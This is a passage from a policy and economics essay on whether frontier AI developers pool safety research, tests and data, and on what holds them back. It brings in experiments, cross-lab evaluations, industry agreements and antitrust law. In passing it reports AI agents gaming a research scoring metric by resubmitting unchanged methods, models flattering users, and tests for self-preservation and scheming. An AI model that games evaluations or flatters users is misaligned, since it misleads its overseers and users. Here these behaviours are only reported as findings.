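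Differences between companies could also make agreement harder. The equal share that helped groups in Cadsby and Maynes's experiment was obvious because everyone had ten tokens and received the same reward. If companies differ greatly in size, one could consider equal payments fair, another could prefer payments in proportion to revenue, and a third could prefer payments in proportion to the danger each company's models pose.

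Frontier developers deal with each other repeatedly, as the players did in many of these experiments, but developers usually don't know when their dealings will end. In theory, not knowing the end point makes it easier to punish free-riding by withholding later contributions. In the laboratory, repetition alone was not enough to sustain contributions. Groups that played together for 25 rounds still stopped contributing when the reward was low. Some groups that had found a stable way to reach the threshold later abandoned it, apparently because members who were contributing more than others wanted the rest to contribute more.

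Companies can also talk for much longer than the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, who exchanged only numbers. Talking probably helped those students, since in Milinski's experiment, where players couldn't make pledges, half the groups failed at the highest risk. But the experiments differed in other ways too. For example, Barrett and Dannenberg's students could avoid a certain loss of €15 by each spending €6, which was a better bargain than Milinski's players had.

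The students' pledges were also much easier to check than a pledge of safety research, because everyone saw how many chips each player had bought and one chip was as good as another.

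## Does pooled safety work have increasing returns?

The models and experiments so far fix the returns in advance. Whether a real safety pool has increasing returns is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between research results, evaluation tools and safety data.

The answer also depends on whether contributors bring only more work, which one rich company could pay for alone, or something the others lack, such as experience with a different model. Most of the measurements below concern the amount of work or the number of AI agents on a task. A study that varied the number of companies contributing to a safety pool would settle the question, but none of the studies cited here does this.

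### Why returns might rise

Exploratory safety research has an upfront cost that stays the same however many people use the results. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout suggests that a single insurer owned by the developers could pay this cost once for all of them. Trout is making an argument about incentives and does not measure returns.

A fixed cost can create a threshold. If the software for running tests costs 6 to build and each contribution is 3, the first two contributions go entirely to building it and produce nothing usable. Once the software exists, each new test may add about as much as the last. A single company could pay the 6 itself, so fixed costs are a reason to expect increasing returns to effort, but not to the number of contributors.

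Contributions from different companies are worth more together than separately when each is of little use without the others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train deception, flattery and other failures out of language models. Improvements carried over to other tests when the agents tried to raise the models' scores on three to five public benchmarks, but not when they worked on only one. If each benchmark came from a different developer, the first would be of little use until others were added. This suggests that a few contributions are needed before pooling helps, but not that returns keep rising as more are added.

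A common testing standard makes every result comparable with every other. If five developers test their models in the same way, the second result allows one comparison, the third adds two, the fourth three and the fifth four, for a total of ten. The number of comparisons therefore grows faster than the number of contributors, although the tenth comparison is probably worth less than the first.

### Why returns might fall

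Researchers who cannot see each other's work often repeat it. In an experiment in *AutoScientists* (2026), six AI agents separately tried to improve the training of a small language model. Five found the same first improvement, and the group spent about a third of its budget on duplicates. The agents that got further took different paths and produced programs that nobody could combine.

Sharing would have prevented much of this waste, which is a good reason to pool research. But even without duplication, pooled research can have falling returns, because contributors tend to solve the easiest problems first and because there is little left to add once a problem is mostly solved.

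Returns also fall when only the best result counts, as with a training method that everyone then adopts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, express this in a formula. If the quality of independent attempts follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts has an expected quality of

μ + σ*a*_*N*,

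where *a*_*N* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution and grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*). The second attempt raises the expected best result by 0.56σ, the third by 0.28σ, the fourth by 0.18σ and the fifth by 0.13σ.

### Ten flaws and five testers

The same work can have rising or falling returns, depending on what counts as the benefit. Suppose a model has ten flaws, and each contributor who tests it finds any given flaw with probability 0.4, independently of the others. All *k* contributors miss a given flaw with probability 0.6^*k*, so the expected share of flaws found is 1 − 0.6^*k*, and the chance of finding all ten is (1 − 0.6^*k*)^10.

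| Contributors | Share of flaws found | Added by the last contributor | Chance of finding all ten | Added by the last contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

If each flaw would cause a separate accident, the right measure is the share of flaws found, and returns fall with *w* = 0.6. If an attacker needs only one remaining flaw, the right measure is the chance of finding all ten. In that case, each contribution up to the fifth adds more than the one before, and each later one adds less.

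Suppose finding every flaw is worth 20 to each of five developers, and a contribution costs the contributor 3. If the benefit is proportional to the share of flaws found, successive contributions are worth 8, 4.80, 2.88, 1.73 and 1.04 to each developer, so two developers contribute and three free-ride. If the testers do the same work but only a complete search has any value, the contributions are worth 0.002, 0.23, 1.52, 3.24 and 3.91. A developer then gains by contributing only if at least three others do, so either all five contribute or none do.

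Under the all-or-nothing measure, each contribution adds more value than the one before until an average of about one flaw remains undiscovered. With 100 flaws instead of ten, the tenth contribution would be the most valuable. Each of five developers would therefore add more than the one before, but together they would have only a 0.03 percent chance of finding every flaw. Even with increasing returns, a pool is not worth having if it has far too few contributions to reach the range where each one adds a lot.

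Some real flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose each contributor finds each of five easy flaws with probability 0.7 and each of five hard ones with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.4, but successive contributions now add 0.40, 0.15, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04 to the share found. The chance that five contributors find all ten flaws is 1 percent, down from 45 percent when all flaws are equally easy to find.

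The pattern changes again if the five divide the work, with each looking for a different pair of flaws and always finding both. Each would then add 0.2 to the share of flaws found, but the chance of finding all ten would stay at zero until the fifth had finished, as in the threshold game where every developer must contribute.

### Research results

Open-source software is roughly comparable to pooled research, because many people contribute to something that everyone can use. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites two conflicting studies of open-source projects. A 2014 study found that output grew more than proportionally with group size, while a 2016 study found that it grew less than proportionally.

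Experiments with AI agents can vary the number of researchers and what they share while keeping other things equal, which is hard to do with people. The experiment closest to a safety pool is by Chen and colleagues, whose agents worked in groups of five and posted their results and code to a shared forum. When they worked on flattery, they closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 17.1 percent without the forum. In a separate comparison, removing a shared survey of published research lowered the result from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck may explain part of the differences. Even at face value, the results show that five agents do better when they share, but they don't show that the fifth agent adds more than the fourth.

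Wang and colleagues used far more agents, on 12 tasks outside safety research that included writing fast programs for graphics chips and formalising a mathematical proof. Fifty agents working separately achieved between 81 and 100 percent of the improvement that 100 separate agents achieved. On eight of the 12 tasks, a team of ten agents that could read each other's notes did better on average than the best of ten separate agents. On the proof, the best of ten such teams scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the best of 100 separate agents.

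Wang and colleagues tested very large teams of agents on four tasks, and scores fell on all four when a team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. One explanation is that large groups tend to settle on a single solution and stop exploring.

The same experiments also separate the effect of more effort from the effect of more contributors. On one task, doubling an agent's working time from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Adding a second agent for the same six hours cost the same but raised the score by 5.4 points.

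Zarov and colleagues found a smaller advantage. They trained AI agents to work together like a small company, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. On a test of mathematical proofs, hiring specialists raised the score from 23.8 to 39.0 percent. But across a wider set of benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole company achieved about four-fifths of the company's gain, so most of the benefit came from writing more text. Zarov and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, which reports diminishing returns as the number of agents rises from one to 100.

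Sharing seems to work best when contributors do different things. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs with 1.9 to 27.5 percent less delay than agents working separately, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than agents that shared but had no special roles. The second range goes higher, so sharing without roles must have been worse than not sharing in at least one case. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents did better than one on three of four tasks, but their progress slowed over time, even when they could communicate.

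Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, found a large benefit from dividing a problem among agents. Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Agents that chose their own directions soon crowded into a few. Giving each agent a different direction at the start led to faster progress and a better final result. Chen and colleagues saw no such benefit when they gave five agents different ideas from human researchers, so the effect may depend on the problem or on the quality of the ideas.

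Together, the experiments fit a pool in which the first few contributors help each other and later ones add less and less. In the synergy example, by contrast, each contribution is worth a third more than the one before. Five developers could still be few enough for returns to be increasing, but the agents in the experiments are mostly copies of one model working on one task, so returns may start to fall at a quite different number of companies.

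### Evaluation tools

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models. In 2024 it launched a companion library of tests, Inspect Evals. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire counted more than 50 contributors to Inspect, including frontier developers, and complained that measurement lacked shared standards.

Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe what it took to run the library, which then had more than 70 tests. The original papers often left out details that others needed to repeat a test, and some of the accompanying code had bugs. With a shared library, these problems need fixing only once. Organisations still waste computing power by running the same tests separately. Abbas and colleagues propose a shared database of trusted results, which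 could reduce this waste.

Management and checking also take more work as the number of contributors grows. The library's volunteers worked in five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten people. They checked each other's work in pairs, and the maintainers investigated whenever a result differed from the original by more than 5 percent, which happened fairly often. To save money, volunteers often ran a test on only part of its data, which could miss rare but important cases.

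UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* library had grown to more than 90 tests by September 2025, according to Arcadia Impact, which managed it at the time. A list in the library has slightly over 100. About 20 of these concern safeguards or scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people overseeing it. Most of the rest measure capabilities such as coding and mathematics, which companies have commercial reasons to test anyway.

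The library later became less open to new code. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the library no longer accepts code for new tests. People can host tests elsewhere and list them in a register, and *About the Register* describes the quality checks on these as fairly minimal. By November 2026, even changes to existing code had to come from contributors the maintainers had approved in advance, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* (2026). The project gives no reason for this. If the maintainers had run out of time to review submissions, more contributors would have added little without more reviewers.

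The library also struggled to raise enough money. UK AISI funded its development and maintenance, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported volunteer coordination, but Arcadia Impact still sought $50,000 to fill a funding gap. That is a tiny sum for a frontier developer, so the library's value to its users probably at least matched its cost, despite the gap.

Tests can become less reliable with use. If the questions and answers leak into a model's training data, the model may do well without having the ability or safety that the test is meant to measure. A published test is therefore not quite a public good, because one developer's carelessness can make it less useful to the others. Abbas and colleagues suggest a central, trusted way to use private tests without exposing them. They also warn of a monoculture in which everyone relies on the same tests and misses the same problems.

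Most of the gains from common standards have yet to be realized. Developers often measure a model's resistance to attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get it to misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when these rates are valid measurements, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that researchers don't agree on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of this testing. Even when two companies publish attack success rates for their models, it may be impossible to tell which model is safer.

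Of the three kinds of pool, evaluation tools therefore have the clearest fixed costs, and it is plausible that their returns rise as more developers use the same tests. But Inspect Evals also shows that someone has to check each contribution and maintain it for years, and this work does not go away as the library grows.

### Safety datasets

Researchers who have measured returns to safety training data more directly mostly find that returns fall early. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples and found that about 1,000 were enough. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), each increase in the number of examples improved safety by less than the one before, and the models refused harmless requests more often. Larger training sets did not improve results for Chen and colleagues' agents.

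In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. That version scored 65 percent in a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Published training procedures for other models used between 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons. But the audit covered only the ten failures that Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so most of the effort in full alignment training may have gone into things the audit did not measure.

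Adding safety data can keep helping at larger dataset sizes when the goal is safety that survives further training. Models often lose some of their safety training when they are trained further on other data. In *LoX* (2025), attacks after such training succeeded 33 percent of the time on a model that had first learned from 22,500 safety examples, but only 15 percent of the time on one that had learned from 65,600. A developer that wants a model to refuse harmful requests today may need only 1,000 examples, while one that releases a model for others to modify may benefit from a much larger pool.

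The mix of training data also matters. When *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* left out harmless requests, attacks succeeded at most 2 percent of the time, but the models refused up to 54.7 percent of harmless requests. Adding harmless examples substantially reduced these mistaken refusals but raised the attack success rate to between 4.0 and 7.3 percent. Similarly, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Brazilian model, reports that increasing the number of harmful prompts behind the training data from 50 to 465 nearly doubled mistaken refusals, because the share of general data fell from about 49 to 10.6 percent. Restoring the balance fixed most of the problem. A later test that varied only the share of general data showed no steady trend, so balance is probably not the whole explanation.

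One company's attack data might therefore become more useful when another adds harmless requests. But a company can collect both kinds itself, and *DataRx* (2026) suggests that the quality of safety examples may matter more than their quantity. The best reason to pool training data is that five companies see more kinds of attack than one. These experiments cannot show how much that wider coverage helps, because they vary the amount, mix or quality of the data, not the number of companies supplying it. They also provide little evidence about incident records, which developers would use mainly to find patterns rather than to train models.

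### Many red teams against one

A red team attacks a model to find its weaknesses, much like the testers in the example with ten flaws. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes crowd-workers who test only the easiest vulnerabilities. If every company hires similar people, each new red team will mostly find weaknesses that earlier teams already found. *Reality Check* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of public testing, because ordinary users may notice failures that experts don't anticipate, such as those in other languages and cultures. When testers differ in this way, their findings overlap less and returns fall more slowly.

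Finding the remaining flaws may also take more effort as models become more robust, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The paper recommends turning red teams' findings into evaluations that developers can run again, so that findings that took a lot of effort remain useful. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team found that testing everything by hand had become impractical and developed PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates part of the work. Other companies can use PyRIT without repeating the work of developing it.

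A fairly simple way to measure the returns directly would be to have several red teams attack the same model separately and record every flaw they find. The overlap between their lists would show how much each additional team adds. None of the studies cited here reports this overlap.

### When AI systems do the research

If returns depend mainly on total effort, a developer with enough computing power could replace the other contributors with copies of an AI system. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

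Agents have also outperformed people on some safety problems. Wen and colleagues' nine agents closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, in five days and for about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent after seven days of tuning earlier methods. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while a researcher cost $150.

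Costs this low could remove the start-up problem for some kinds of research. In the synergy example, the first developer contributes without waiting for anyone once the cost falls from 3 to below 2. But developers also have less reason to pool cheap research. If five developers each spent $18,000 to find the same method, they would waste $72,000 in total, which would hardly matter to any of them.

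A method that works in one setting may also need adapting to work in another. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they did not adapt the method well enough. A rival would have to do similar work before benefiting from a pooled result.

More agents do not necessarily provide more independent evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., UK AISI, 2026) argues that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes because they share weights, training and data. In the example with ten flaws, suppose every copy overlooks the same five flaws and finds each of the others with probability 0.8. One copy still finds 40 percent of the flaws on average, but a million copies will never find more than half. A single agent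 from a rival with different blind spots could then be worth more than all the additional copies.

Rivals' agents may not be that different, though, because they would read the same published research. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 percent of the methods that agents proposed against flattery used the same basic technique, apparently because it dominates that research.

Automation also makes good tests more valuable, because agents can produce methods faster than people can check them. In a small pilot described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a research team generated material with AI faster than its members could evaluate it together. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Those evaluations must also be hard to cheat on. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods,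 mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

Many important questions in alignment research have no clear test. One example, from Bowkis and colleagues, is how much experiments on today's models show about a more capable successor. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, and agents that learn from human approval may become good at producing convincing mistakes. A developer can use computing power to generate more arguments and experiments, but it may still need outsiders to find what its own researchers and agents have both missed.

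## What do frontier developers share now, and what holds them back?

Frontier developers already let some outsiders, including rivals, look for mistakes their own researchers missed. They also exchange some information, write some papers together and have paid a little into a common fund. In 2026 they added plans for common standards and outside audits. However, they have done much more to agree on how to test models than to pay for research that everyone can use.

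### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by November 2025, when Felstead analysed the legal position of such groups. Members can contribute to a pool in two ways.

The first thing frontier developers share is money. The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models. It started in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, part of which came from philanthropists. Even if the four founding companies had paid $10 million by themselves, they would have averaged $2.5 million each. By 2026, top technology firms were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The fund's starting money is about 0.01% of $100 billion.

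This comparison makes developers look less generous than they are, because they do most of their safety research themselves and publish part of it. But the fund is very small, even though it is the clearest case of developers paying jointly for research that none of them controls.

The second is information. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement under which members can tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings each member supplies, or whether some members only read what the others send.

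### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August.

Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine human oversight. It found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model tested except o3 flattered users to some degree.

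OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to get around their safety training, invented facts or schemed. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions but resisted those attempts less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In the test for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. The OpenAI models refused less often and made more errors.

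Free-riding is hard in an exchange between two companies because either can stop testing if the other does. This exchange also took fairly little extra work, since both companies already had the tests. Each got an outside view of its own models and could see how its tests worked on models it had not trained.

The arrangement would be harder to extend to more companies. If five developers all tested each other, each would have to test four rivals' models and would get four reports on its own models. Each new partner would add work, but its report would probably repeat more of what earlier reports had found, like the later testers in the example with ten flaws.

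The exercise also came too late to affect the release of the models it covered. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the two companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. They may equally have wanted to keep their next products secret from a direct competitor.

### Papers written across companies

Researchers at rival companies were working together before the companies had formal agreements. The 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback had authors at both OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google owned. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations published a paper about models that write out their reasoning before answering. They urged developers to preserve the ability to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

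A December 2026 paper by van der Weij and colleagues has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and two safety research organisations, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. It sets out a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread in a model during reinforcement learning.

Everyone can use these papers, so they are full contributions to a shared pool. The companies mostly give up some of their researchers' time, and the researchers get credit that readers don't. Researchers can also write a theoretical paper without access to a rival's unreleased models or internal records. Joint papers are therefore weak evidence of whether companies would share things that are expensive to make or risky to reveal.

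### A planned standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

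The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. They first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then decided to proceed without the government and hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

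Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). At the end of September it was still a plan, and it was unclear how the body would enforce its standards.

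The model for the new body is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees, and a federal agency oversees it. A private body for AI couldn't require developers to join. A company that stayed out could adopt any published standards without paying. But it couldn't claim a certificate reserved for members, so the certificate might persuade companies to pay.

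A company's incentive to stay out also depends on what the body does. Writing standards costs relatively little, and three companies that want them can easily split the cost. Running large-scale tests on every new model, as Hassabis proposed, would cost far more. But much of that money would pay for testing the members' own models, which would add to the pool of safety research only if the members shared the tests or the results.

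Common tests become more useful as more companies adopt them, so the three founders could still make joining more attractive to others, but only if companies want their models compared.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

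The developers promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire independent auditors to check whether the controls work, and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports. The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

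The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have a board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

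Each company pays for its own auditor and its own controls, so the accord doesn't create a shared pool. It might still create demand for one, because six auditors will need ways to test whether a company's controls work, and it would be cheaper to develop these once than six times.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The table shows which companies take part in each arrangement.

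| Company | Forum member in November 2025 | Joint evaluation in 2025 | Planning the standards body | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | No | No | Yes |

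Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all four. They were also the only participants in the joint evaluation, which required the most direct work on a rival's models.

### Is anyone free-riding?

The table doesn't show who is free-riding. A company that did not sign the accord declined to make promises about its own controls, but that isn't the same as using anyone else's research. Nvidia and SpaceX were outside the Forum in 2025, but they could not free-ride on its warnings because those were for members.

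Free-riding on published research is possible but hard to detect. Any developer can use a rival's published training method and keep its own improvements secret, and outsiders can't tell how much it is withholding. Companies also rarely publish comparable figures for their spending on safety research.

Even good spending figures could be hard to interpret. Suppose one company spends $200 million a year on safety research and publishes half the results, while another spends $20 million and publishes everything. If a dollar buys equally useful research at both, the first company contributes five times as much but also withholds $100 million worth of results. The second looks like the free-rider if we compare the two contributions, but the first does if we compare each contribution with what that company could have shared.

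The best signs of underfunding come from shared projects with public budgets. The Forum's fund is small, and the Inspect Evals library struggled to raise money. We would expect this if each company hoped that others would pay, but also if companies preferred to fund research they can direct, using models and staff that outsiders don't have.

### Other reasons to share

Companies that share safety research may do so to improve their reputation, attract staff or avoid regulation, rather than to improve the shared pool.

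One aim of the joint evaluation was to show that competing companies can work together on safety. Taking part gives a company an example to cite when customers or politicians ask whether it takes risks seriously. Recruitment probably matters too, because developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care strongly about safety. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he complained publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". A company that lets its researchers publish may find it easier to hire and keep people like Leike.

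There is better evidence that politics influenced the 2026 agreements. They followed warnings from departing researchers and security incidents involving AI. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. At a state dinner the week before the accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about what it became, according to a source quoted in Gold (2026), *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. But the companies can't have expected the accord to rule out regulation for good, because it says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

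In the models' terms, all three motives raise a developer's own return, so they can make even the first contribution worthwhile, which increasing returns cannot do. But they reward contributions that other people notice. A company that shares for its reputation has good reason to publish an impressive paper but little reason to circulate a record of its near misses. A company that shares to avoid regulation may stop when the threat passes.

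These motives also make it harder to find a critical mass in the history. Two companies took part in the joint evaluation in 2025, three were planning a standards body by September 2026, and six signed the accord later that month. The increase may not mean that cooperation spread because more companies joined, since the three arrangements involve different commitments and public alarm about AI was growing at the same time.

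### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Courts would usually judge joint research and shared tests under the rule of reason, but the way developers pay for them could create antitrust risk. Felstead gives the example of companies that agree not to undercut each other's prices so that they can all afford safety research. A court could condemn that agreement automatically, without weighing the benefits of the research. A joint fund with fixed contributions would carry less legal risk, as long as its members did not coordinate their prices.

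Agreements to pause development are legally riskier than pooled research because they limit output directly. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which all developers pause similar work when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A company that pauses by itself faces little legal risk, but a contract between rivals to pause could be automatically illegal. Developers might have a better case if they all used the same auditor and promised to pause when that auditor reported a failure at any of them, but they would still be restricting each other's output.

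This distinction matters for the planned standards body. US law already applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop technical standards. The companies would take a larger legal risk if they also agreed to stop work when one of the others failed a test.

An unusual promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same issue. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to limit output. The charter's conditions are so vague that the question may never arise.

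In the 2026 article, Felstead proposes several ways to make cooperation legally safer. One builds on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so a carefully designed safety pool could probably qualify already. Felstead wants Congress to extend the act to agreements that restrict output for safety reasons, but a pool of research or tests doesn't need that extension.

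A second option is to copy the exemption that Congress created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. This would suit incident records best, because companies may need to warn each other before their lawyers have time to study the question.

The government could also act without Congress. Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines that described which collaborations between competitors were unlikely to cause concern. Felstead suggests reviving them with explicit protection for safety research. Andrew Ferguson voted against withdrawing the guidelines and later became the commission's chair. He is also a vice chair of the task force that met the accord's signatories in December 2026. His vote doesn't prove he would support a special rule for AI, but the companies could ask him. They could also ask the Justice Department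 to review a specific proposal in advance.

Guidelines would give less protection than a law. Businesses and individuals bring most US antitrust suits, and a promise of restraint from two government agencies would not stop a competitor from suing.

It is unclear how much competition law holds developers back. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law permits, which suggests its uncertainty was real. But developers have since signed an information-sharing agreement, tested each other's models and planned a standards body, all without new legislation. The law may still have made them more cautious about what they share. A company that doesn't want to share can also use the law as an excuse.

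Some competitors fear too much cooperation. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding what they are. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the worry is reasonable. A test that costs the same for every company burdens a small one much more, and the companies that design it may choose requirements that their own models already meet.

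Reserving a pool's benefits for contributors makes free-riding less attractive, as in the earlier games, but it may also keep smaller rivals out of the market if the largest developers keep useful tests or certificates to themselves. The pool could admit anyone who contributes and charge smaller companies less. Competition authorities would then have less to object to, and companies that would otherwise free-ride would still have to pay something.

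### Secrets, lawsuits and staff

Safety research is often hard to separate from the rest of a company's work. To explain how a safety method works, a developer may have to reveal how it trains its models. Detailed test results can show rivals what an unreleased model can do. Publishing a trade secret also ends its legal protection. Confidentiality agreements can help within a small group, but its members have to trust each other not to use what they learn in their own products.

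Lawsuits are another reason to keep incidents quiet. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A detailed account of a failure could help other developers avoid it, but it could also help a plaintiff. Protection from antitrust suits would not solve this problem, because these claims are about the harm an incident causes, not cooperation between rivals.

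Employees also need to know what they may say to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. All three dispute the company's account, and OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns.

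Whoever is right, researchers at any developer may now be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators. Companies can agree to share tests and incident records, but their employees have to decide which details matter and explain them. If employees don't know which conversations could get them fired, they will probably leave out details that would have helped an evaluator or a rival's safety team.

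## Does competition between developers cancel the gain from sharing?

A shared detail that helps a rival's safety team may also help the rival's next product. The games so far include what a developer gains from the pool and what it gives up to contribute, but leave out any harm to it from its rivals' gains.

Suppose instead that each developer loses a fraction θ of its rivals' average gain from the pool. A contribution worth *m* to every developer brings its contributor *m* directly but costs it θ*m* through its rivals. Contributing therefore pays only if

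*m*(1 − θ) > *c*.

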